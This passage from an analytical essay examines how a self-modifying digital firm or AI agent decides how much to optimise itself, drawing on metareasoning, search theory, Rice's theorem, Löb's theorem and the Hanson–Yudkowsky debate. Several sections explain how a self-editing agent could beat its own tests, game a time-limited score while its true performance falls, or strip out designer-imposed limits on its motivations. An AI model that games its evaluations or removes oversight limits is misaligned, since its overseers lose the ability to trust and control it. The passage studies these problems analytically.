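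Set against Scott's four conditions, though, the firm looks worse than most states:

| Scott's condition | In the worst state schemes | In a firm that edits itself |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified picture | Timber records, village maps | A few test scores for billions of numbers |
| Confidence in planning | Faith in scientific management | Varies, and higher if past edits have gone well |
| Power to impose the plan | Great, but officials have to carry it out | Nearly complete, since it can overwrite any file |
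| Subjects unable to resist | People could still flee or work slowly | Most parts can't object at all |

The firm can read every number in its network, whereas no Prussian official could inspect every tree. But the firm still has to summarise those numbers before it can decide anything, and the summary may leave out whatever the games contribute. The network's skill at finding a way round closed roads could be a kind of metis, present in its behaviour but not described anywhere.

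The last row may be the most worrying. When Tanzanian farmers went back to their old plots, their return was evidence that the new ones were bad, though the government mostly treated it as disobedience. Even a brutal government gets this kind of warning, but an agent that deletes one of its own modules does not, because the module can no longer resist.

If the parts do respond to the plan, they may adapt to its measure rather than its purpose. In 1798 France began taxing houses by their number of doors and windows, a convenient sign of their size. People built houses with fewer of them, which Scott says harmed the health of the rural population for over a century. If the firm gives its modules server time according to how often other modules call on them, and keeps training them under that rule, training will favour modules that generate unnecessary calls, even if none of them has anything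 like a motive. Modules from outside suppliers might generate such calls on purpose.

Hayek's approach would let the modules decide. The firm could give each one a budget and make it bid for server time, so that the route planner would pay for the games if they improved its routes. The firm would not have to judge what the games are worth. But the route planner can pay only for benefits it can detect, and it would detect none from the games for most of the ten years between floods.

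System administrators have a cheaper method, called a scream test, for old equipment whose purpose nobody knows. They switch it off without removing it and wait to see who complains. The firm could suspend its games for a month and record every unanswered request from another module. That would reveal a hidden dependency in billing within days, but would miss one that matters only when the roads are closed.

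## Deciding how much self-optimisation is worth its cost

A month without the games is an easy experiment, but it still takes some of the firm's attention, and forks, simulations and outside advice take more. At some point, investigating a habit uses more resources than the habit itself. Reasoning about how much reasoning or optimisation is worth doing is called metareasoning, and it has its own mathematical theory.

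### The value of thinking first

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the central idea in 1991. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it, the value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the agent's choice, minus a penalty for the time and resources it uses. An agent should keep computing while some computation has a positive value, and then act. The same reasoning applies to tests and other ways of gathering evidence. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which is about AI agents that operate ordinary software, also applies it to checking results and notes that gathering evidence can mean acting on the outside world.

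Suppose the firm is 80% sure its games are useless, and the deletion would be hard to undo. Under the break-even rule, it should keep them, so it gains nothing. If a study could settle the question for certain, the firm would delete the games in 80% of cases, gaining 1.9% of a year's income after installation costs. The average gain is 1.52%, which is the most it should pay for the study. If the deletion is easy to undo, the firm should delete the games without a study, for an average gain of 1.4%. The same study is then worth only 0.12%, so reversible edits deserve much less thought.

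A computation that can't change an agent's decision leaves the agent worse off, because it still uses resources. The self-model that was right 60% of the time had this problem.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If each test costs 0.01% of income, the firm should run no more than 152 tests on average when the deletion is hard to undo, and 12 when it is easy. A particular investigation can run longer than the average. In one of their examples, an option succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time, and the agent keeps sampling, with no fixed limit, as long as the numbers of successes and failures stay nearly equal.

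Finding the best policy exactly is usually infeasible, so a common shortcut is to ask whether *one* more computation would be worth it. This shortcut tends to stop computing too early. Suppose a good test result is 1.2 times as likely if the games are useless. One good result raises the firm's confidence that they are useless from 80% to 83%, still below the 84% it needs, so a single test looks pointless, but two good results would raise it to 85%. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the shortcut favours another computation, the best policy does too, so the shortcut errs only by stopping too early.

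### When to stop looking for a better design

The firm also has to decide how many new designs to try. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, describes this kind of problem as a search through closed boxes, each holding an unknown reward. The searcher pays a fee to open each box and may stop at any time and keep the best reward found so far.

The solution gives each box a *reservation price*, *z*. This is the reward already in hand at which opening the box would be exactly break-even. If there is no delay, *z* is the number for which

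*c* = expected value of max(*x* − *z*, 0)

where *c* is the fee and *x* the unknown reward. The searcher opens the box with the highest reservation price first, and stops once the best reward found is above the reservation price of every box still closed.

Suppose the firm can try as many designs as it likes, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A new design beats *z* with probability 1 − *z*, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − *z*)/2 on average. So *c* = (1 − *z*)²/2, which gives

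*z* = 1 − √(2*c*)

To put this in the firm's terms, let a design of quality 1 raise its yearly income by 10%. If trying a design costs 0.2% of a year's income, *c* is 0.02:

| Cost of trying a design (*c*) | Stop at (*z*) | Most that is left ungained | Average number of designs tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.002 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 16 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 500 |

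In the top row, the firm may stop with 0.2 still to gain, or 2% of its income, which is what it spends on games. Cutting the cost a hundredfold cuts the amount still to gain only tenfold. As the firm gets closer to the best design, a new design is less likely to be better, and any improvement is smaller, so the benefit of another try falls in proportion to the square of the remaining gap.

This assumes the firm can see how good a design is after trying it. The number of trials needed to detect a gain grows with the inverse square of its size, so a firm near the top, where gains are smaller, has to pay more for each comparison. If *c* rises in proportion to the number of trials, making each trial a hundred times cheaper shrinks the gap only about threefold.

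When the boxes differ, the rule can put a riskier option first. In Weitzman's example, a company can research two ways of making the same product. One costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The other costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. The safer project is worth far more by itself (55.5 compared with 19.7 after interest), yet the company should start with the riskier one because its reservation price is higher (about 58 compared with 56). If the riskier project fails, the company can still research the other. Only the good outcomes affect the order, because the searcher doesn't have to keep a bad result.

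### Rare successes, accidents and experience

Good designs may be much rarer than an even spread implies. If a design has a chance *p* of achieving a gain *R* and otherwise achieves nothing, Weitzman's formula gives *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*. Suppose a success is worth 2% of income and each attempt costs 0.1%. If one attempt in ten succeeds, *z* is 1%, so the firm should search unless it already has a gain of at least that much, but if only one in a hundred succeeds, *z* is −8% and the firm should not search at all.

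Cheaper attempts help in proportion here, but they help very little when many things have to be right at once. Suppose a design has ten parts and is only as good as its worst part, and each attempt gives every part a new random quality between 0 and 1. If an attempt costs 0.02, the firm should stop once the design's quality reaches about 0.13, which can leave up to 0.87 ungained. Cutting the cost a hundredfold still leaves up to 0.57 ungained. A firm can avoid this problem by improving its parts one at a time, but only if the design is modular.

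Weitzman also mentions that opening a box might cause an accident that ends the search and wipes out the rewards. If each design the firm tries has a 1% chance of doing this, and the designs' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the firm should stop once it finds a design worth at least 0.87, even if trying more costs nothing. When search is cheap, the risk of an accident matters more than the cost of each attempt, so testing designs on sealed-off copies may do more to extend self-redesign than faster computers.

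The basic rule also assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, but agents usually learn from their attempts. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation prices still give the best strategy for a large class of learning rules. Experience can raise the firm's standards without making it any more thorough. If practice makes every new design better by 0.2, the range becomes 0.2 to 1.2 and the stopping point rises from 0.8 to 1.0. The firm ends up with a better design, but one that can still fall up to 0.2 short of the best possible. Experience reduces this shortfall only if it makes attempts cheaper or near-best designs more common.

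### Choosing how to choose

To use Weitzman's rule, the firm has to know how the quality of new designs varies and what each attempt costs. Finding this out takes effort, and so does deciding how much effort to spend on it.

Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, describes an infinite regress in deciding how much to think. Let *P* be a problem, such as which design to use, and let *F*(*P*) be the problem of solving *P* while also counting the cost of thinking about it. Solving *F*(*P*) takes thought too, which leads to *F*(*F*(*P*)), and so on. Economists had proposed that people choose an "optimal imperfection" by thinking until the cost of a little more thought equals its expected benefit. Conlisk asks why someone who can't find the best answer to *P* should be able to find the best answer to *F*(*P*), which is often harder.

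*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) treats the regress formally. One of its examples is a choice between $100 and a payment that depends on whether a certain 500-digit number is prime. An agent can know the rule for the payment without knowing the amount. It could calculate the answer, but it may not know how long that would take. It could buy a book of algorithms to find out.

Lipman starts with a list of the available actions and adds every procedure for reducing the agent's uncertainty about them. These procedures bring new uncertainty, for instance about how long they take, so he adds procedures for reducing that too, and repeats the process. He then asks whether the list is ever complete, so that it contains every way of investigating every option on it.

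An ordinary infinite sequence of additions to the list is generally not enough, because a procedure could use one computation from every level and so belong to none of them. Lipman therefore continues the sequence past infinity, using the transfinite numbers of set theory. He proves that the list eventually stops growing, provided no single computation draws on too many kinds of uncertainty. The ordinary sequence is enough under restrictions that would suit a digital firm, such as a limit on the number of steps and a finite set of possible outputs.

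Once the list is complete, the agent picks the option that looks best to it and has no further question about how to decide. This ends the regress for a theorist, who can say without contradiction that a limited agent chooses the option it considers best. It helps the firm little, because the proof doesn't show how to construct the list, the agent's view of its options may be badly wrong, and no procedure on the list can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

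### Ways to stop the regress

People stop deliberating all the time, and *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) takes the philosophical problem to be explaining what makes it rational to stop. Some replies to the regress problem explain this, while others explain only how an agent stops.

The simplest way to stop the regress is to follow a fixed rule, such as testing every edit for two weeks. Nobody has to work out that two weeks is best if firms that tested for much longer or shorter have already failed. Conlisk thinks that some process of this kind, such as learning or adaptation, seems necessary to escape the regress. But the firm can still ask whether two weeks is right now that its market has changed. Unlike an animal, which mostly can't rewrite its instincts, a self-editing firm can always reopen that question and change its rule.

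In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian proposed judging an agent's whole program instead of its separate decisions. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program on the same machine would do better in the same environment. This standard avoids demands that no program could meet. A chess program that always finds the right move eventually may take 10^50 times too long, and a program that works out the ideal amount of thought for each move may use up its time doing so.

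Suppose a firm could run one of three programs. The first accepts or rejects edits by a quick rule and gains 1% a year. The second studies each edit, and gains 2% but spends 0.6% on the studies. The third also works out how long each study should be, which raises the gain to 2.2% and the spending to 1%. The second is the best, with a net gain of 1.4%. A program that put more effort into deciding how to study edits would be another candidate with its own net gain, so the firm doesn't need to ask separately whether the second program should have done so.

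Bounded optimality removes the regress from the question of which agent is best, but a designer still has to find that agent. Russell and Subramanian could construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. The computer scientist Sanmay Das points out that it is unclear which future problems a designer should plan for, and that designing the best agent is typically intractable even when the designer knows them. An agent redesigning itself is its own designer, so it still has to decide how long to spend looking for a better program.

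A third approach is to learn from experience when to stop. *Learning to select computations* treats each computation as a move in a game, where every move carries a penalty and the final decision brings a reward, so an agent can practise. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to language models, which may otherwise reason at length about easy questions. After training, the agent no longer has to analyse each decision about how much to think. This ends the regress by moving the choice earlier, to when somebody decides how long to train the agent and on which problems.

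The last reply is that higher levels of planning soon stop mattering. Suppose a habit costs the firm 2% of its income, and planning the investigation well could save at most a tenth of that, or 0.2%. Planning the planning could then save at most a tenth of that again, or 0.02%. If any serious thought costs at least 0.05%, the firm should plan the investigation but not plan the planning. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) makes a similar point. If an agent already reasons well, perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, because it reaches the same answer with more computation.

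This gives the firm a good reason to end the regress, because it needs only a rough upper limit on what more thought could save. It doesn't solve the regress, though, since the limit is itself an unexamined estimate. Returns also may not diminish when one choice affects many later ones. A better way of choosing tests might save only 0.02% per edit, but that adds up to 4% over 200 edits, which is more than the habit costs.

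### Differences too small for selection

If firms stop searching while some waste remains, competition might still remove it by favouring firms that happen to waste less. Competition is limited too, because luck also affects which firms leave copies.

Suppose a market has *N* firms, half playful and half lean. Each generation consists of copies of the one before, and lean firms have an advantage of *s* per generation. In the first generation, selection raises the lean share by about *s*/4, while luck moves it up or down by about 1/(2√*N*). The random changes partly cancel out, so after *t* generations they add up to roughly √*t*/(2√*N*). After *N* generations, luck alone can move the share by about a half, which is enough to eliminate either type, while selection adds only about *sN*/4. If *s* is much smaller than 1/*N*, the outcome therefore depends mostly on luck.

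The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the exact odds in 1962 for populations of this kind. Starting from an even split, the lean type eventually takes over with probability of about 1/(1 + e^(−*Ns*)):

| Lean firms' advantage | 100 firms | 1,000 firms | 100,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 52% | 73% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 52% | nearly 100% |

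In a market of a thousand firms, selection would almost certainly remove the games, but it would barely affect a habit with a disadvantage of only 0.01%, because luck would matter more. Harris's model, in which even the smallest advantage eventually wins, leaves out this kind of luck.

*N* here is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which luck would have as much influence as it does in the real one. It is usually smaller than a simple count. If ten of the thousand firms produce nearly all the copies, the effective size is closer to ten, and even a 2% advantage wins only about 55% of the time. A million copies of one firm add little to the effective size if they all prosper or fail together.

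Some slightly wasteful habits can persist by luck, without any agent having chosen to keep them. But luck can eliminate the games as easily as it can preserve them, and a habit lost by chance may never come back. The total waste that can persist this way is also limited. If one firm has fifty habits that each put it at a 0.1% disadvantage and its rival has none, the rival has an advantage of about 5%, which is easily large enough for selection to act on.

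### A rival that never stops searching

A relentless rival might pay for searches that everyone else skips. But the payment comes out of the same income that the rival needs for growth. Suppose several firms search the same range of designs, at 0.2% of a year's income per design, and keep going until they reach different standards:

| Stops at | Cost of the search | Average gain per year | Net gain after one year | Net gain after ten years |
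|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 9.0% | 8.0% | 89% |
| 0.94 | 3.2% | 9.7% | 6.5% | 94% |
| 0.98 | 10% | 9.9% | −0.1% | 89% |

The most thorough firm finds the best design, but after a year it is worse off than if it had never searched. It takes ten years to catch up with the least thorough firm, and by then the firm in the middle is ahead of both. So a patient firm should search further than an impatient one, but not indefinitely. If the market changes after three years, the extra searching is wasted.

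The objection is stronger where a slightly better design wins the whole market. The last 1% of quality may then be worth far more than 1% of income, so each firm has a reason to keep searching long after the improvements themselves are worth less than the search costs. Firms in this kind of contest tend to keep little slack, because they spend on search what they could have spent on games.

Copying changes the calculation more than determination does. If a hundred firms use the same discovery and share its cost, each pays a hundredth as much, and the group should search until at most 0.02 remains to be gained, instead of 0.2. A firm with a hundred branches can spread the cost this way by itself, and a supplier can do it by selling the finished module. But if rivals can copy a discovery without paying, every firm would prefer that another firm make it, and the search may stop earlier than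 it would without copying.

A discovery also has to work in the firm that copies it. A faster way to store road maps would probably help any delivery firm that uses the same format. But finding that one firm's games are useless is weak evidence about another's if the two trained separately and their games are entangled with different skills. In copies of a single design, the games are entangled with the same skills, so one investigation can serve all the copies. The habits most likely to be worth leaving alone are therefore those that use few resources and are rare among agents.

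## Whether greater intelligence removes the limits

The firm in these examples isn't very clever. It predicts its own behaviour not much better than chance, and it can't afford to investigate its cheaper habits. If a much more intelligent firm could do both, slack would depend on a temporary weakness. How much intelligence helps depends on what causes each limit:

| Limit | Kind | What greater intelligence changes |
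|---|---|---|
| No single method can judge every possible edit correctly | Logical | Nothing, though an agent can still judge many useful edits |
| Some designs take exponentially many steps to improve fully | Computational | Little, unless the agent finds a shortcut |
| Agents predict their own behaviour badly | Practical | Perhaps a lot, but a smarter agent may be harder to predict |
| Small gains take many trials to detect | Practical | Makes trials cheaper and picks better edits to try |
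| Floods come once a decade | Practical | Gives the agent better ideas of what to simulate |

### Programs that contain their own description

A complete self-model has to include itself, but a program can have one without storing an endless series of models inside models. The logician Stephen Kleene proved this in 1938 with his recursion theorem. For any computable rule *f* that turns one program into another, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. A programmer can therefore write any program as if it had its own full source code available.

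The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own code. It contains a template with a gap, and instructions to print the template with the template itself in the gap. It can't contain a literal copy of itself, because a part is always shorter than the whole. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues compare this to the mathematician John von Neumann's 1940s design for a machine that builds copies of itself. The machine carries a tape that describes everything except the tape. One part follows the tape to build a new machine, and another copies the tape without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself.

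A digital firm could therefore hold a complete description of itself and simulate itself for a limited time. But Kleene's theorem guarantees only that the firm can obtain the text of its program, and Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor showed how little a complete record of the parts can explain. The firm also can't always predict its own decisions. If one of its components could always forecast them in time, the firm could look up each forecast and do the opposite, making the forecast wrong.

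### No test is right about every edit

Checking how a program will behave is much harder than checking whether its text contains the word "game". Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, shows that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no method can take any program, always finish, and always answer correctly whether the program has that property. "Performs better than the present version" is such a property.

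Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show how to build an edit that defeats any given test. Suppose a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and scores 0 otherwise. The present version scores 0. By Kleene's theorem, someone can write an edited version that contains the test and its own code, and does the following:

1. It runs the test on itself.
2. If the test accepts it, it outputs 0.
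3. If the test rejects it, it outputs 1.

If the test accepts this edit, the edit is useless, and if the test rejects it, the edit is an improvement. So no test that always finishes can be both *sound* (it accepts only improvements) and *complete* (it accepts every improvement).

Moser and colleagues also rule out some ways round this. Instead of judging every edit, the firm might search a list for one good edit, if there is one. The search fails when the list has one edit that is good only if the search doesn't choose it, followed by copies of the present version. Using a random test doesn't help either. If such a test always finished and was wrong at most a third of the time on every edit, a computer could work through all the test's possible coin flips, take the majority verdict and get a perfect test. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for someone to build the bad edit, but the bad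 edit still exists.

These proofs apply to an automated test of any intelligence, but the firm may still be able to find out whether a particular edit is an improvement. A test that rejects everything is sound. A more useful test accepts only edits that come with a proof, as a Gödel machine does, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. Unlike the edit in the proof, deleting the games has a result that doesn't depend on the firm's verdict.

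A supplier that has learned how the firm tests its modules might produce an edit closer to the one in the proof. Greater intelligence makes it easier for suppliers to beat the tests and for the firm to notice, so the firm may gain nothing if both become smarter.

The firm can avoid the logical problem by setting a time limit. If the score counts only what a program does within a million steps, and the list of edits is finite, the firm can run every edit and compare the results. The proof no longer applies, because an edit that ran the whole test inside itself would exceed the limit. But the guarantee then covers only the time-limited score.

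Moser and colleagues prove that this score can rise at every step while the true score falls. Suppose the firm does ten tasks correctly but too slowly to count, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. Each test correctly measured which tasks the firm could do in time, and nobody tried to cheat. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. A more intelligent firm could run longer tests, but it would still have to choose a time limit.

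### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

The firm may want a successor that makes its own decisions, since checking every decision would defeat the purpose of having one. Suppose the firm insists on a proof that the successor will act well, and the successor takes an action only if it can prove from the firm's own axioms that the action is good. The firm then has to prove that whenever its axioms prove an action good, the action really is good.

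The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why the firm usually can't trust its successor's proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains his theorem: if a proof system can prove that a statement is true whenever the system proves it, then the system can prove the statement. So the firm can trust its successor's proofs only if it could already prove their conclusions itself. If it trusted them about everything, it would also trust them about "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1.

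Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, now called the Löbian obstacle, for self-modifying agents in 2013. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine rewriting its own code can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound. An agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but if every generation weakens its successor's axioms, each can prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, however, found two ways to build an endless line of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a set strength.

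The obstacle also affects many models of agents that don't involve mathematical proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces it to three common assumptions: an agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes whatever its logic can prove. These assumptions lead to contradictions if the agent can reason about its own beliefs and also assumes they are true. Most models in game theory and computer science build on logics of this kind, so the paper offers two replacements.

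A formal system can trust itself to a limited extent. The standard axioms of set theory can prove that any finite selection of those axioms is consistent, although they can't prove this about all of them together unless they are inconsistent. *Working through a small tiling result* proposes another approach, which is to change what the agent has to prove about new successors. It traces the failure in one toy example to requiring a proof of fixed length to show that all future proofs, of any length, can be trusted.

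An agent can also settle for high probability instead of proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason this way. They sketch conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself. One condition is that its rewards depend only on its behaviour, not on how it thinks. Another is that it doesn't work against itself across separate decisions.

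One of their examples shows why they need the second condition. An agent chooses a red or green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, red has the higher expected payoff, so it may choose red twice. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself to plan both choices together. Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying to rule out this problem by assumption, because the agent then trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are good.

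The firm doesn't usually need a proof. Under the break-even rule, it can delete its games if it is 84% sure that they are useless, or 24% sure if the deletion is easy to undo. Löb's obstacle is more serious for an agent that wants to make a huge number of edits it can't undo. To have a 99% chance of surviving a billion edits, the agent needs each one to carry a risk of ruin of about one in 100 billion. Establishing this by testing would take around 300 billion trials without a failure. The agent would need something close to a proof, fewer edits, or a working backup.

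### The introspection threshold

Von Neumann thought machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improvement. They define introspection as a program's ability to simulate its own code for a limited time. A self-improving program with this ability simulates itself, evaluates the result, and writes a modified version that can do the same.

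Their paper combines theorems, an analogy and a reading of other people's experiments, which support its claims to different degrees:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A program can simulate, evaluate and edit itself | Proof, using Kleene's theorem |
| Such a program can reach any other program through a series of working versions | Proof |
| A self-contained program that can make any chosen edit to itself needs an internal description of itself | Proof, within their formal model |
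| No method can recognise every improvement | Proof, using Rice's theorem |
| Self-improvement degrades below the threshold and continues above it | Conjecture, by analogy with von Neumann's machines |
| Current language models show only partial introspection | Judgement, based on a review of experiments |

The second result means that the program can change any part of itself, including the part that makes the edits. It can store a new editor as data, switch control to it, and then overwrite the old one. But being able to reach a better design doesn't mean the program can find it. The proof reaches a given program by counting through all possible texts and accepting every one, and a text of 100 bytes comes after at least 10^238 others.

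The proofs also don't establish that a program above the threshold will improve. It still needs a good way to evaluate its edits, and the theorem derived from Rice's theorem rules out a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their claim about current models as a judgement about architecture that doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They point out that a language model can't read or change its own weights while it runs, and that they are far too large to fit in the text it can process at once. The experiments they review conflict on whether models have any special access to themselves. In one, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on it could. In another, models had no such advantage when predicting their own judgements of grammar.

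The analogy has another weakness. Blind mutation and selection produced every species on Earth, even though Zhang and colleagues put blind mutation below the threshold. A population of firms could likewise become leaner without any firm understanding itself. If the threshold is real, it limits what one agent can do alone, but competition between many agents might get past it.

### More intelligence, and more to understand

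Faster thinking does little to overcome computational limits. If each extra part doubles the number of steps needed, as on some of Kaznatcheev's landscapes, an agent that thinks a million times faster can handle only about 20 more parts in the same time. Recognising a pattern that makes the search easier could help far more, and an intelligent agent should be better at that. The agent can also settle for a good design instead of searching for the best one.

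The practical limits may be permanent for a different reason: a smarter agent is usually more complex. Suppose a mind with 1,000 parts has to check every pair of them for interactions. That is about 500,000 pairs, while a mind with 10,000 parts has about 50 million. Even if the larger mind thinks ten times as fast, it takes ten times as long to check itself. In this example, the agent falls further behind in understanding itself even as its general understanding improves.

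This isn't inevitable. An agent could become more capable by running the same design on faster computers, which would give it no more to understand than before. Dividing a mind into modules also helps. If parts interact only within groups of 100, the larger mind has just ten times as many pairs to check, so it can check itself as quickly as the smaller one could.

A more capable agent could also run more tests. With 100 times as many trials, it could detect effects a tenth as large. It could inherit its predecessors' records too. These might help a great deal, because in Hunter and colleagues' experiment the best predictor of fine-tuning's side effects was what the same training had done to other models. Old records become less useful when the new design works differently, so an agent that changes its architecture has to gather much of this evidence again.

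*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a system designed from the start to represent its own structure in a form that it can analyse and rewrite. The system grows from a small amount of code written by its designers, continually adding components and deleting those that perform badly. A prototype learned from observation to converse with people in real time. The designers don't let the system rewrite how its motivations are managed, so that it can't escape the limits they set. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that something outside the program would have to enforce a restriction like this, because a program able to edit all of itself could remove it.

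Understandable designs are probably less efficient. The fastest version of the table multiplication program was much harder to read than the first, and keeping modules separate prevents some useful shortcuts. Suppose an understandable design costs the firm 3% of its income each year but makes it 98% sure of its edits instead of 80%. If failed edits are hard to undo, as with deleting the games, none is worth making at 80%, but at 98% each gains about 1.7% on average. The understandable design therefore pays for itself if the firm has at least two such edits to make each year. A firm with few edits left would do better with a leaner design that it can't understand, though it might regret this when its market changes.

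Ordinary software partly avoids this tradeoff, because programmers write readable code and a compiler turns it into fast instructions. An agent with a reliable compiler for its own mind could edit a readable version and run a fast one. No comparable compiler exists for large neural networks.

### Many small insights or a few large ones

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a 2008 blog debate in which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how quickly an agent could improve itself beyond its rivals. Hanson asks readers to imagine a company called UberTool that uses its tools to build better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries.

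Hanson's closest real example is Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Their tools hadn't made them dramatically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

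Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's process was not recursive enough. Engelbart's tools helped his team but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI could improve the system that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky cites the rise of human brains as a case where one kind of mind pulled far ahead of the rest. The factors he considers most important are how quickly an agent's output becomes a resource for its next improvement and how much each success helps it win again.

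Their disagreement matters for slack because it affects how far one agent can get ahead. Suppose progress depends on 1,000 equally important insights, and each of two firms has an even chance of finding any one of them. Each finds about 500, and the gap between them averages about 18, or less than 4% of what each has found. If progress depends on a single insight, there is an even chance that one firm finds it and the other doesn't. Hanson calls the second kind of design "lumpy". He expects leads to be smaller where information leaks and where competitors share standards or depend on each other for supplies.

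Results from the coding agents that rewrite themselves give some support to Hanson's view, since most of the gains came from ordinary features such as better file editing. But the agents' language model stayed fixed, so these experiments don't test what happens when an agent improves the model, which does most of its thinking.

### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that self-improvement would probably slow down. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that slow progress in one area holds back progress in others, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady improvements in what computers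 can do.

An agent that gets better at research can offset some of this. Suppose the firm's first improvement takes a month, and every improvement makes it 10% faster at finding the next. Whether it speeds up depends on how quickly the problems get harder:

| Each improvement is harder than the last by | Time needed for the 21st improvement |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 months |
| 10% | 1 month |
| 20% | 5.7 months |

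In the first row, the model predicts an infinite number of improvements within 22 months. That is impossible, so something else would have to slow the firm down, such as waiting for real deliveries to test its ideas. In the last row, the firm keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Thorstad's examples make the last row more plausible, although chips kept improving for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers. Digital agents might multiply much faster by copying themselves.

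Copying helps less if the agents can do only part of the work, because the rest still limits the pace, as Thorstad's point about one area waiting for another implies. Suppose a company's AI agents take over a quarter of its research and finish their share instantly, while people do the rest as fast as before. The research then takes 75% as long as before, so it goes only a third faster. The agents would have to take over half the work to double the pace, and 90% to make it ten times as fast.

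### Falling behind together

Competition depends on relative ability. As with slow code, no firm loses customers because of a weakness that every firm shares, so a permanent limit could protect the games indefinitely if it affected all firms equally. Logical limits affect all firms but still allow many useful edits. Practical limits can be very unequal, since one firm may have better records, more computing power or a design that is easier to understand.

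Suppose a thousand firms each start with even odds that their games are useless and a self-model that is right 60% of the time. None can reach the 84% confidence needed for a deletion that is hard to undo. One firm then develops a self-model that is right 95% of the time, finds that its games are useless and deletes them. With an advantage of 2% per generation, its copies make up half the market after about 350 generations, or just under seven years at one generation a week.

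Hanson's leaks would prevent this firm from getting far enough ahead to replace the others, but they wouldn't preserve the games. Firms kept their useless games because they didn't know they were useless. If the better self-model becomes available to everyone within a few months, all these firms can delete them at about the same time.

A very large lead could have the opposite effect on the leader. If one firm gets so far ahead that no rival can threaten it, it no longer has to be efficient. It could then bring back games, but would do so only if it still valued them.
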